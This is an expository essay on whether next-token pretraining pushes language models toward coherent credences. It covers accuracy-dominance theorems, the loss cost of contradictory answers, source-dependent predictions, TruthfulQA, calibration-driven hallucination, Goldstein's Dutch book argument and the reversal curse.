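The theorem compares an incoherent forecast with a better coherent one, but it does not rank incoherent forecasts against each other. In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, De Bona and Staffel (2017) examine whether being less incoherent is better for someone who cares only about accuracy. They find that reducing incoherence and improving accuracy are compatible but not equivalent aims, and that certain ways of reducing incoherence always improve accuracy.

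They measure incoherence as the distance from a forecast to the nearest coherent one, using the distance that belongs to the scoring rule. Under the log score with equal weights, this distance for a claim A and its negation is the extra loss from disagreement, which is 0.0493 nats when the two answers imply credences of 0.8 and 0.6 in A. The pooled answer saves this amount whether A is true or false, and no other forecast can guarantee a larger saving. A forecast that saved more in both cases would also save more on average for someone whose credence in A was 0.710. That is impossible because the log score is proper, so the pooled answer is already that person's best forecast.

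Reducing incoherence is guaranteed to lower the loss only if the credences move in the right direction. Moving both credences halfway towards 0.710, from 0.8 and 0.6 to about 0.755 and 0.655, reduces incoherence and lowers the loss whether A is true or false. On text with a target of 0.7, the excess loss falls from 0.0498 to 0.0124 nats. Raising the 0.6 to 0.8 instead removes the incoherence entirely, but it lowers the loss only if A is true, and on the same text it raises the excess loss to 0.0563 nats.

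Staffel later extended the argument in her book *Unsettled Thoughts*. In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek describes her result as showing that some small move towards coherence both guarantees greater accuracy and reduces the losses a clever bettor can force. He argues that this strategy needs a small change to explain why less incoherence is better.

Pretraining moves each answer towards its own target, at a rate that depends on the context's weight, rather than towards the nearest coherent forecast. A model can therefore become less coherent for a while as it becomes more accurate. Suppose "Is A true?" is a hundred times as common as "Is A false?", and a model's answers to both initially imply a credence of 0.9 in A, when the target is 0.7. If the answers can change independently, training corrects the answer to the common question long before the other.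 When the common question's answer implies a credence of 0.7 and the other's still implies nearly 0.9, the total excess loss on the two questions has fallen by about 99%, but the answers now contradict each other.

### Applying the theorem to pretraining

The theorem concerns a forecaster whose every forecast receives a score and who forecasts facts. Pretraining differs on both points.

**A contradiction adds nothing to the loss if one of the questions never occurs in the text.** If that question occurs but is rare, the penalty is small. It cannot exceed the weight of the rarer context multiplied by KL(q_1 ‖ q_2), where q_1 is the answer in the common context and q_2 the answer in the rare one. This limit holds because Heskes defines the pool as the distribution with the smallest average divergence, and q_1 is one candidate. For credences of 0.8 and 0.6, the KL term is 0.0915 nats. The penalty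 is 0.0493 nats when both questions have a weight of 1, but 0.0009 when the rare question's weight is 0.01. Asking the common question more often would barely raise the smaller penalty.

**The answers must have compatible targets.** If writers say "yes" to "Is A true?" 80% of the time but "no" to "Is A false?" only 60% of the time, a model that matches these rates has contradictory credences in A, 0.8 and 0.6, but no excess loss. A coherent model gives A the same credence in both contexts, so its loss is higher.

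The theorem assumes that one fact settles every forecast, but next-token loss scores the tokens that writers produce, and one writer may answer "yes" to "Is A true?" while another answers "yes" to "Is A false?". For that pair of answers, the contradictory model's loss is −ln 0.8 − ln 0.4 = 1.139 nats and the pooled model's is 1.581, so the coherent forecast does not always have the lower loss. If writers answer independently and 70% of them believe A, this pair occurs 21% of the time. The pair "no" and "no" is equally common, and there the pooled model's loss is 1.581 nats and the contradictory model's is 2.120. Averaged over all four possible pairs, the pooled model has the lower loss, by 0.0493 nats.

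A weaker guarantee holds even if the text is factually wrong. If the frequencies in the text are coherent, an incoherent model's excess loss on the questions is at least as large as its degree of incoherence, with each question counted by its context weight. This is because the degree of incoherence is the smallest excess loss the model could have on any coherent set of targets, and the actual frequencies are one such set. For example, in the Cairo forecasts, a model that gives 0.95 to rain on Tuesday and 0.55 to rain that week has an excess loss of at least 0.272 nats on any text where the share of writers who report rain on Tuesday is no larger than the share who report rain that week, even if the writers are wrong about the weather.

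Language models also choose among thousands of tokens, not just "yes" and "no". The formula for disagreement allows any number of replies, but it requires each reply to have the same target probability in both contexts. If writers answer "Is A true?" with "yes" and a reworded version of the question with "indeed", the two contexts have different targets even though all the writers agree about A.

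### How small the cost becomes

The calculations so far give each question a weight of 1, but the weights in a real corpus are tiny. If each of the two questions makes up one scored prediction in a billion, the disagreement between credences of 0.8 and 0.6 adds 0.0493 × 10⁻⁹ nats to the average loss. In a corpus of 482 billion tokens, the size Yang used, each question would appear about 482 times, and the contradiction would add about 24 nats to the total loss. If the model's loss averaged 2 nats per token, that total would be about 964 billion nats.

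The added loss is proportional to the context's weight, so a contradiction on a question ten times as common adds ten times as much loss. If the 482 appearances were spread over many wordings, each wording would have a smaller weight, and a contradiction in any one of them would add correspondingly less loss.

A general habit of contradiction raises the loss more than an isolated contradiction does. If a model disagreed with itself by the same amount on a million different pairs of questions, each with the same weight as this pair, the loss would rise by about 0.00005 nats per prediction. Those questions would make up 0.2% of all scored predictions in the corpus. The loss therefore favors learning how negation works in general much more strongly than fixing the answer to any particular negated question. In both cases, though, the increase is small compared with the reduction the model might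 get by predicting common words a little better, which matters if it cannot make all these improvements at once.

### Accuracy against coherence for limited thinkers

Thorstad (2024) argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that for thinkers with limited time and attention, the ways of thinking that give the most accurate judgments are often not the most coherent, though sometimes they are. The dominance theorems, by contrast, seem to show that coherence and accuracy go together.

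One of Thorstad's examples is judging which of two cities is larger. A simple method, which psychologists call "take the best", runs through cues in order of reliability, such as whether the city has an airport, and stops at the first cue that favours one city. It never produces circular judgments, but a single cue can outweigh all the rest. Thorstad's improved method continues until one city is ahead by two cues. He gives three cities these scores on five cues, listed from most to least reliable.

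| | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Cue 3 | Cue 4 | Cue 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| City B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| City C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the method compares A with B, A is one cue behind after the second cue but then catches up, and the method stops after the fifth cue and judges A larger. It judges B larger than C after four cues, and C larger than A after only two. These three judgments cannot all be right. Thorstad expects the new method to be more accurate because, as the required lead grows, it approaches a simple count of cues, which in many settings predicts about as well as linear regression. He leaves a full study of its accuracy to others, so the gain in accuracy in this example is plausible but untested.

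He names two general causes, variety and complexity. A thinker with many methods is more likely to have one that suits a given problem, but may use different methods on similar problems and reach conflicting answers. More sophisticated methods use different information, or different amounts of effort, depending on the situation, so the same object can receive different judgments. In the cities example, the method uses five cues for one pair and two for another.

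Thorstad accepts the dominance theorems but finds a trade-off between coherence and accuracy in the process that produces credences. The theorems compare only finished sets of credences. To become more coherent, a thinker has to change the process, and after a certain point the changes reduce accuracy. He concludes in *Accuracy and Coherence*, a short summary of the argument, that incoherent judgments do not directly imply that the thinker was irrational.

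One could keep the accurate method and repair its answers afterwards, since the theorems guarantee that some repair improves the score whatever the facts. In the example, adding up each city's cue values gives 6 for A, 5 for B and 2 for C, and comparing these totals can never produce circular answers. But this requires reading every cue for every city. Thorstad notes that always using all the available information would remove the incoherence, but says that limited thinkers often can't do this. His trade-off is therefore between accuracy, coherence and effort, and a thinker with enough time could escape it. The repair is harder still for a language model, because it requires the answers from several separate contexts at once.

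Defenders of coherence have other options, which Thorstad also considers.

- They could say that coherence is a requirement of rationality, but that people should not always do what rationality requires. This concedes that a thinker can be blameless, or even praiseworthy, for being incoherent.
- They could insist on coherence at any cost, and would then have to explain why it matters more than being right.
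- They could weigh coherence against accuracy, and would then have to say how much each counts.
- They could choose a broad type of method for its accuracy and then apply it as coherently as possible. Thorstad has some sympathy with this, but doubts that coherence should take complete priority even at that later stage.

Pretraining compares settings of a model's weights, each a whole method of answering, by how well they predict the text. Coherence counts only as far as it improves prediction. Thorstad's argument is therefore relevant to language models, although his examples concern people and all-or-nothing judgments. Like his thinker, a model of limited size may reach a lower loss with separate rules for exam questions and casual conversation than with one rule that answers both alike. Whether it does depends on how hard each rule is for the network to learn. The argument shows only that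 a lower loss and more contradictions can go together, even where each contradiction adds to the loss.

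## When contradictory answers are the best prediction

The penalty for disagreement applies to contexts in which writers give each answer in the same proportions. The proportions often differ, because answers depend on where, when and for whom people write. Books printed before 2006 usually list Pluto as a planet, and later ones usually do not. English-language schoolbooks mostly count seven continents, while many Latin American ones treat the Americas as one. A parent may tell a child that Father Christmas brought the presents but tell another adult that they bought them, and vampires may be real in a novel. In each case the target distribution changes with the context, so a model with zero excess loss changes its answer too.

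Some of these pairs stop being contradictions once the reader fills in a date or a definition, but others remain contradictory. If encyclopedias mostly affirm a claim A and forum posts mostly deny it, one group is wrong, but that makes no difference to the loss.

### The cost of forcing one answer

Suppose a model has to give the same answer q in several contexts. Context *i* has weight w_i and its own target p_i, and the weights add up to W. Let p̄ be the ordinary weighted average of the targets. The excess loss is then

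Σ_i w_i · KL(p_i ‖ q) = W · KL(p̄ ‖ q) + W · [ H(p̄) − Σ_i (w_i/W) · H(p_i) ]

The derivation takes three steps.

1. Each KL term equals −Σ_x p_i(x) ln q(x) minus the entropy H(p_i).
2. Because ln q(x) is the same in every context, the weighted sum of −Σ_x p_i(x) ln q(x) depends on the targets only through their average. It equals W · [H(p̄) + KL(p̄ ‖ q)].
3. Subtracting the weighted entropies gives the formula.

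The best shared answer is p̄, which makes the KL term on the right zero. The remaining expression, in square brackets, is the weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence between the targets, which is zero only if all the targets are the same. The pooling uses the ordinary average, instead of the geometric mean in the formula for disagreement, because there are several targets and one answer.

Suppose encyclopedias answer "Is A true?" with "yes" 95% of the time and forums 40% of the time, and the question comes up equally often in both. If a model must give "yes" the same probability in both contexts, the best choice is 67.5%, and its average loss is 0.631 nats per prediction. A model that gives "yes" 95% in encyclopedias and 40% in forums has an average loss of 0.436 nats, which is 0.195 nats lower.

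| "Yes" in encyclopedias | "Yes" in forums | Average excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 0 |
| 67.5% | 67.5% | 0.195 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.257 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.349 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.572 |

No set of answers predicts the text better than those of the model in the first row, even though they leave it open to a Dutch book. It would pay 0.95 for a ticket on A in the encyclopedia context and 0.60 for one on not-A in the forum context, which would cost it 0.55 for certain. If A is true, the model in the last row is the most accurate about the world, but it has the highest loss in the table.

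Giving the same prediction in two equally common contexts adds at most ln 2 (0.693 nats) to the loss, and it adds that much when the targets are certain and opposite. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with trigram models, older language models that predict each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", the right continuation is "her mind", and after the same sentence about a man, it is "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it must give the same answer and is wrong at least half the time.

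Giving the same answer in both contexts also adds less loss when one context is rare. If encyclopedias supplied only one in a hundred of the questions about A, the best shared answer would be 40.55%, and using it in both contexts would add an average of 0.0069 nats per prediction. A model could miss the difference between the sources with almost no increase in loss, just as it could miss a contradiction in a rare context.

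### Prompts that leave the source open

A prompt rarely names its source, so the best predictor has to estimate it. The predictor then averages the sources' answers, weighting each source by its probability given the context. If the prompt gives no clue and the two sources are equally common, the average is 67.5%. If slang in the prompt makes a forum 90% likely, the average is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 95% = 45.5%. The weights depend on how often each source produces such a text, not on how reliable the source is.

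Anything in the context can be a clue to the text's source, including an earlier answer. Suppose the text begins with an unidentified writer saying "no" to A. Forum writers say this 60% of the time and encyclopedia writers 5%, so the probability that the text comes from a forum rises from 50% to 92%. Now take an unrelated claim B, which encyclopedia writers affirm 90% of the time and forum writers 20%. If answers to A and B are independent within each source, the best predicted probability of "yes" to B falls from 55% to about 25%, even though the text contains no new evidence about whether B is true.

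The wording of a question is also a clue to its source, so credences can be incoherent even if every writer is coherent. Suppose encyclopedias answer "yes" to "Is A true?" 95% of the time and to "Is A false?" 5% of the time, while forums do so 40% and 60% of the time. Suppose also that 90% of the occurrences of "Is A true?" are in encyclopedias and 90% of the occurrences of "Is A false?" are in forums. The best prediction of "yes" is then 89.5% for the claim and 54.5% for its negation, which add up to 144%. Each source's answers add up to 100%, so the excess comes entirely from the two questions appearing mostly in different sources.

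### Common falsehoods and TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) showed the conflict between prediction and truth in practice. It used 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. The models tested were GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-Neo/J and UnifiedQA, which had further training on question answering. The largest GPT-3 did best when given a prompt that encouraged helpful answers, and human judges rated it truthful on 58% of the questions. A person with internet access reached 94%.

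Larger models generally did worse. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call false answers that are likely in the training text imitative falsehoods. A larger model matches that text better, so it should repeat more of these falsehoods.

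Two features of the design probably exaggerated the trend. Lin and colleagues built 437 of the questions by discarding those that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which counts against that model in particular. They also scored "No comment" and irrelevant true statements as truthful, which favours small models that give uninformative answers. But the same trend appeared in GPT-Neo/J, although nobody had filtered the questions against it, and in a multiple-choice version, which doesn't reward vague answers. When the researchers changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better.

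The prompt significantly changed GPT-3's truthfulness, as one would expect if the context affects which kind of writer the model imitates. It did not significantly change the share of answers that were both true and informative, which was 21% for the best model, so the gain in truthfulness probably came mostly from non-committal replies. Rewording the questions barely changed the scores, and the largest models still did worse than smaller ones. This fits a model that repeats the same misconception however the user phrases the question. TruthfulQA measures truth, so a model that gave the superstition in every context would fail it without contradicting itself.

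Lin and colleagues also reported outside results in which newer models from several companies scored better, though still far below the human. They credited the improvement to the new mechanisms in each model. Kalai and colleagues cite later work in which training on human or AI feedback reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Neither result shows that the next-token loss stopped rewarding popular errors, since the feedback comes after pretraining.

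The 2021 trend need not continue in larger base models either. Once a model repeats a common error as often as the error appears in its training text, extra size can't make it do so more often. Extra size might even reduce these errors, because the test's default prompt was a series of trivia questions with answers. A model that recognised this as a quiz, where answers are usually right, would predict fewer superstitions.

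### Errors that come with calibration

A base model would make some errors even if every sentence in its training text were true. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider facts that follow no rule, such as a stranger's birthday or what somebody ate for lunch. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of such facts in new text that are missing from the training text is about the share of training facts that occur exactly once. A calibrated model, one whose probabilities match the frequencies in the text, must give that much probability to facts missing from its training text. It can't tell which candidates are true, so it spreads the probability over many plausible ones, nearly all false. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text occur only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

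Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining produces calibration. Suppose the responses that a model gives more than some threshold probability account for 60% of its total probability but only 50% of the text. Scaling their probabilities down slightly and the others up would lower the loss. So if the model can make this adjustment, the two shares are equal at a minimum of the loss. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before its reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

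Errors of this kind often appear as contradictions. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, for Kalai's birthday three separate times. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though the birthday is in autumn. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its answers in two chats will differ 99.7% of the time. Its credences are still coherent, because its probabilities are the same in both chats and sum to 1. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never contradict itself, but it would be bad at predicting text that gives dates.

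The argument does not justify most contradictions. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear repeatedly or follow rules, such as arithmetic. The relation between a claim and its negation also follows a rule. Their kind of bound also gives no information about yes-or-no questions. The 2025 version starts with the share of facts seen exactly once and subtracts 2 divided by the number of possible wrong answers. The amount subtracted is 2/364, about 0.005, for birthdays, but it is 2 for a yes-or-no question, which makes the bound negative. Kalai and colleagues cover such questions with a different theorem, which ties the error rate to how well the model's probabilities can separate right answers from wrong ones.

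Calibration doesn't guarantee coherence either. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 67.5% in both encyclopedias and forums is calibrated over the two sources together, because the answer is "yes" 67.5% of the time. A model that gives 95% in encyclopedias and 40% in forums is also calibrated, but its average loss is 0.195 nats lower.

### Clashes that come only from sampling

The birthday answers disagreed because the chat system drew them at random, as in the two chats about the Nile. If a model gives A a probability of 0.7 in each of two contexts, and a "yes" or "no" answer is sampled in each, the two answers disagree in 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of cases.

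For the encyclopedia and forum contexts, the number of clashes depends on both the credences and the way the system picks a reply.

| Credence in A (encyclopedia, forum) | Clashes when sampling | Clashes when taking the most probable reply | Average excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.40 | 59% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.675, 0.675 | 44% | 0% | 0.195 |
| 0.95, 0.95 | 9.5% | 0% | 0.572 |

Making the credences agree removes only about a quarter of the contradictions between sampled answers, and the rest come from uncertainty. Greedy selection, which always takes the most probable reply, removes contradictions between answers that share a credence but makes answers based on different sources contradict each other every time.

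### Goldstein's argument

Greedy selection can also create contradictions between different questions, even if the underlying probabilities are coherent. The philosopher Simon Goldstein builds a general argument on this in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*. He assumes that an ideally rational model would be semantically coherent, meaning that its token probabilities derive from one set of probabilities over the propositions that strings express. Such a model must give "yes" to "Is A true?" the same probability as "no" to "Is A not true?".

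Suppose A and B cannot both be true and the model gives each a probability of 0.4. It must then give "A or B" a probability of 0.8. Under greedy selection, where the model always gives its most likely answer, it denies A, denies B and affirms "A or B", which is inconsistent. Some philosophers accept this inconsistency in people too, because they think a speaker may assert whichever answer is most likely. Goldstein therefore considers stated probabilities and then bets.

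Now the user asks how likely A, B and "A or B" are, and the model is uncertain which number to give. Goldstein represents this uncertainty as three hypotheses about the probabilities, each coherent. The last row is the weighted average of the three.

| Hypothesis | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| P2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| P3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
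| Most probable reply | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

P1 is the most likely hypothesis, and the replies for A and for B come from it. But P2 and P3 give the same answer for "A or B" and are together more probable than P1, so the reply for "A or B" comes from them. If the model treats its replies as prices for bets that pay 100 dollars, it buys a bet on A for 30 dollars, buys one on B for 40 and sells one on "A or B" for 30, losing 40 dollars whatever happens.

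Preferences can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the ordering A>B>C has a weight of 0.4 and the orderings B>C>A, C>A>B and C>B>A have weights of 0.2 each. The model then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with a probability of 0.6. Someone could charge it a small fee for each swap and keep it trading in a circle indefinitely. Sampling makes this worse, because the model can draw on a different ordering for each question.

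The conclusion requires the model to be more uncertain than the title suggests. If a single hypothesis has a weight above one half, its reply to every question is the most probable, and greedy replies are coherent. Goldstein states this condition and argues that models will often be uncertain enough because next-word prediction favours spreading probability over several answers. Text on many subjects does vary that much, but competent writers agree on arithmetic, so the best predictor can be nearly certain there.

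In these examples the token probabilities, which the next-token loss acts on, are coherent by assumption. The contradiction appears only when the system converts them into a single reply. Goldstein notes that a person uncertain between P1, P2 and P3 would report the weighted average, as in the last row of the table, which is coherent. A user could compute the same average from the model's token probabilities, or by asking each question many times and averaging the numbers. His Dutch book therefore works against a system that acts on single replies, but does not settle whether pretraining produces coherent credences.

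Goldstein also considers changing the token probabilities themselves to make the replies consistent. A model could deny A, deny B and put all its probability on denying "A or B". He objects that this would predict the text badly, since people who accept A usually accept "A or B". If writers affirm "A or B" 80% of the time, giving "yes" a probability of 0.49, just low enough to make the greedy reply "no", adds an average of 0.205 nats to the loss each time the question comes up. Raising "yes" to A from 0.40 to 0.51 also makes the replies consistent, because the model then affirms A, denies B and affirms "A or B". This adds less, an average of 0.024 nats per question about A, but it still increases the loss, so better prediction would reverse the change.

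He expects accurate prediction to push token probabilities towards semantic coherence, because human conversation is mostly logical. The encyclopedia and forum example shows a gap in this reasoning. Each person's answers may be consistent, but if different people use each of two wordings, the best predictions for those wordings may still contradict each other. The loss can then penalize semantic coherence.

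Goldstein's results concern questions put to the model separately, and he accepts that a single conversation is different. If the context contains the replies "30%" for A and "40%" for B, a very capable model could predict with certainty that "70%" comes next for "A or B". This matches the earlier result that consistency within a document can lower the loss. He suggests that each conversation might contain its own agent, with beliefs that end when the conversation does. He compares this to a person with incoherent preferences who stays consistent by remembering earlier choices and sticking to them.

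*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) also predicts that language models are open to Dutch books, but its reason is that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to less than 1 and that equivalent sentences get different probabilities. If these are string probabilities, the shortfall resembles that of the "airplane" completions and is weak evidence about credences.

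### Whether a norm of coherence applies to base models

Goldstein treats incoherence as a failure of rationality, but Hofweber and colleagues argue that it is not a failure in base models. In their terms, something is irrational if it breaks norms that apply to it, as a person with contradictory beliefs does. It is arational if the norms do not apply to it, as with a toaster.

Part of Hofweber and colleagues' case is their doubt that base models have beliefs. They think a base model's internal states are more like imagining than believing, and someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. They also argue that people's beliefs ought to be free of contradictions because people learn from a world without them. A base model learns from writing that contradicts itself, so requiring it to be coherent would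 go against its task. They add that if the text is incoherent enough, a model's credences in a claim and its negation may both exceed 50%.

The encyclopedia and forum example produces this, with 89.5% and 54.5%. But contradictory writing isn't enough to make the best predictions incoherent. If half of all writers affirm A and the other half deny it, however the question is worded, the text is full of contradictions and the frequencies still sum to 1. The best predictions become incoherent when the writers who answer one wording differ from those who answer the other, or when writers answer both wordings inconsistently. So the conclusion of Hofweber and colleagues holds for some questions and not for others, depending on how the answers are distributed.

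Hofweber and colleagues accept that coherence norms do apply to models with further training for truthfulness. Such a model aims at accuracy about the world, so it becomes relevant that, for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast always scores better. They make the same allowance for a model pretrained on text that its developers selected for being true, but not for one whose text merely happens to be true. Further training also makes contradictions hard to diagnose, because a chat model that contradicts itself may be failing at truthfulness or succeeding at imitating its pretraining text. To separate the two, they propose training on synthetic text whose incoherence researchers can control, and they report that in related work the model's probabilities appeared to track the incoherence of the text.

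### One world, many speakers

These contradictory answers may not mean that the model is incoherent. A historian of astronomy can say what a medieval scholar would have answered about the Earth's motion without believing it. Likewise, a model might represent a single world in which A is almost certainly true, and separately represent that encyclopedias affirm A 95% of the time and forums 40%. "A is true" and "a forum writer will say that A is true" are different propositions, so no axiom requires their probabilities to match. The model's contradictory answers would then be accurate predictions of what different writers say.

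In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) describe a view, held by some researchers, that a model trained on many authors simulates agents and has no beliefs of its own, only those of whichever author it is currently simulating. They suggest this could explain why edits to a fact in a model often fail to carry over to other contexts, since it is unclear whose belief the edit changes. They also cite evidence that models sometimes learn more from reliable sources than from noisy ones during later training, which would be hard without some way of telling them apart. Goldstein points to classifiers that researchers have trained to estimate from a model's internal states whether a sentence is true. The classifiers' estimates sometimes differ from what the model says.

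These findings make it risky to infer incoherent representations from contradictory answers, but they don't show that pretraining produces a single coherent picture of the world. A model that stores a credence in A along with a description of each source's habits would have the same loss as a model that stores only a separate table of answers for each source, if both predict 95% and 40%. Hofweber and colleagues add that a false but simpler picture of the world could sometimes be the more efficient way to learn the text. On their account, even a true picture wouldn't amount to belief in a base model, because its function would still be to predict text.

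Keeping the speaker fixed is one way to separate the two explanations. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends giving a model one role, such as a weather forecaster, for a batch of questions and testing coherence only within that role, because it isn't clear that answers should agree across roles. *From Prompts to Posteriors* includes a test that could be used this way, in which the probabilities of six events, each contained in the next, must never decrease. Suppose a prompt makes the encyclopedia context unmistakable, and the model still gives 95% to A and 30% to its negation, when encyclopedias give 95% and 5%. A difference between speakers can't explain that contradiction, which adds 0.201 nats to the loss on average each time the negated question comes up.

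## Contradictions in contexts that the training text never tests

A context that never occurs in the training text contributes nothing to the loss, so the loss does not penalize a contradictory answer there. The model still gives an answer, which depends on how its training on other contexts generalizes and is sometimes wrong.

### Rare contexts and absent ones

Long contexts almost never recur word for word, so it is only useful to call a class of contexts absent from the training text, such as all contexts that describe a film and call for its director's name. If a class is rare, it has little weight in the loss, but each occurrence still moves the model slightly towards the right answer. If the class is absent, training does not act on it directly, even with more passes over the same text.

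Whether a class of contexts is absent depends partly on the size of the corpus. Suppose a class accounts for one in every 482 billion predictions in the text that writers produce. A random corpus of 482 billion tokens, the size Yang used, would contain it once on average, and about 37% of such corpora would not contain it. With ten times as much text, the chance of missing it falls to about 0.005%. Many contexts that are absent from a smaller corpus are therefore merely rare in a larger one, except those that writers never produce.

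### The reversal curse

The best-known example of an untested context is a question that reverses the order in which the training text states a fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-3 base models on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". One set of 30 facts always put the name first, and another set of 30 always put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept its order. A third set stated its facts in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models could learn that facts are reversible.

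The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, then answered prompts whose wordings it had not seen in training, so all of these contexts had zero weight. For facts trained with the name first, it gave the description 50.0% of the time when prompted with the name, but it never gave the name when prompted with the description. For facts trained with the description first, it answered correctly 96.7% of the time in the trained order and 0.1% of the time in reverse. Training carried over to new wordings but not to the reverse order.

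The failure also shows in the probabilities. When the prompt gave the description, the correct name had an average log-probability between −9.9 and −11.4 nats in eleven of twelve runs across four model sizes, or roughly one chance in 36,000. Statistical tests found no difference between its probability and that of a randomly chosen name.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) attributes this to left-to-right training, in which the sentence "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B from a context that contains A. The loss also scores the tokens of A, but only given the text before them, which does not include B, so no term scores A given B. Berglund and colleagues call the resulting update "myopic" because it depends on predicting B from A and not on any later need to predict A from B.

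Bayes' rule does not supply the missing direction. The probability of A followed by B determines the probability of A given that B comes later, but only for sentences that begin with a name and end with a description. "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" is a different string, and the model can give it any continuation without changing the probabilities of the strings it trained on.

Berglund and colleagues also tested facts that models had learned in pretraining. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs. Asked about the parent, it named the celebrity in only 33% of those pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as success. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order of the names occurred in the training text, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about individuals. Llama-1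 base models, which had no such later training, showed the same gap. Berglund and colleagues cite two other studies that found the effect outside finetuning. One trained models from scratch on synthetic text, and the other estimated how strongly individual pretraining examples influence a model's output.

### Size, data and remedies

GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters failed equally on the reversed questions. More text helps only if it contains the missing order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the problem persists with trillions of training tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, by which a few things are mentioned very often and most are mentioned rarely, so many obscure facts appear in only one order. They propose training on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping chosen pieces such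 as names intact.

The training objective also matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, reached about 80% on one reversal task where Llama scored 0%.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, isolated which part of the training objective makes the difference. In one dataset, a small model trained from scratch saw 19,800 facts in both orders and 200 facts in only one. After plain next-token training, its accuracy on the reverse of those 200 was still near zero. They compared this training with two objectives that hide words and train the model to recover them. BERT-style training lets the model read the text on both sides of a gap. Masked finetuning keeps left-to-right prediction but puts a copy of the sentence with gaps before the full sentence. For the datasets with real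 language, they used the pretrained models BERT-Large and Gemma-3 4B.

| Dataset | Next-token training | BERT-style training | Masked finetuning | Either masked method, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | near 0% | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows the results when the researchers never hid the "source", which is A in "A is B". Training then never scored a prediction of A from B, and reversal failed completely under both methods. Even the models that succeeded at reversal seemed to store the two orders separately. Their internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier could not distinguish reversed pairs from some kinds of unrelated or loosely related pairs. This test covers only linear structure, so the models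 could still connect the two orders in a more complicated way.

Another approach partly teaches a model to reverse facts without putting reversed facts in the training text. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, first analysed a one-layer transformer with simplified attention. Gradient descent moves towards the parameters that fit "Alice's husband is Bob" and are, by a certain measure, as small as possible. If nothing in the data requires a link from Bob to Alice, this solution gives every candidate for Bob's wife the same score. Adding sentences of the form "The name of Alice is Alice" changes which solution is smallest, and the correct wife then gets the highest score.

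In a pretrained model with a billion parameters, that exact sentence did not work, and the model often answered that Bob's wife was Bob. The researchers raised reversal accuracy from near zero to about 50% by writing "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". This sentence adds no information about who married whom, but it makes the model predict "Alice" in a context about wives. Accuracy was nearly 100% for one-token names and 10% for three-token names. Text that adds no new facts can therefore affect which of two solutions with equally low loss a model reaches.

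*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) conjectures that the reversal curse arises because a model represents the same thing inconsistently, for example when it is the subject of a sentence and when it is the object. The paper's remedies work well, but it acknowledges that they rely on designs tailored to the reversal task.

### Two known facts and their combination

While reversal concerns one fact, *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies questions that combine two, such as "the birthplace of the mother of *a*". The model has to answer without first writing out the mother's name.

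One experiment used an invented world of two separate groups, each with 500 entities and 5,000 facts. The training text contained all 10,000 facts and 10,000 sentences that each combined two facts from the first group, but none that combined facts from the second. A model that had learned a general way to combine facts could still answer questions that required combining facts from the second group, but a model that had only memorised combinations could not.

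Three baseline architectures answered at most 1.2% of these questions. One was an ordinary transformer with eight layers, and another passed its input twice through the same four layers. The third, DiscoLoop, also fed its predictions from the first pass into the second. Zhang and Chen then designed a family of models called Baton, which gives the second pass the intermediate entity (here, the mother) in the form it would have as a word in a sentence. When they scored only the final answer of each sentence, the version called Baton-Q₀ learned to answer nearly all the untrained combinations and kept this ability. With the full next-token loss, which scores every token as pretraining does, accuracy peaked at 78% on average but fell to 49% by the end of training. Final accuracy ranged from 14% to 86% across six runs.

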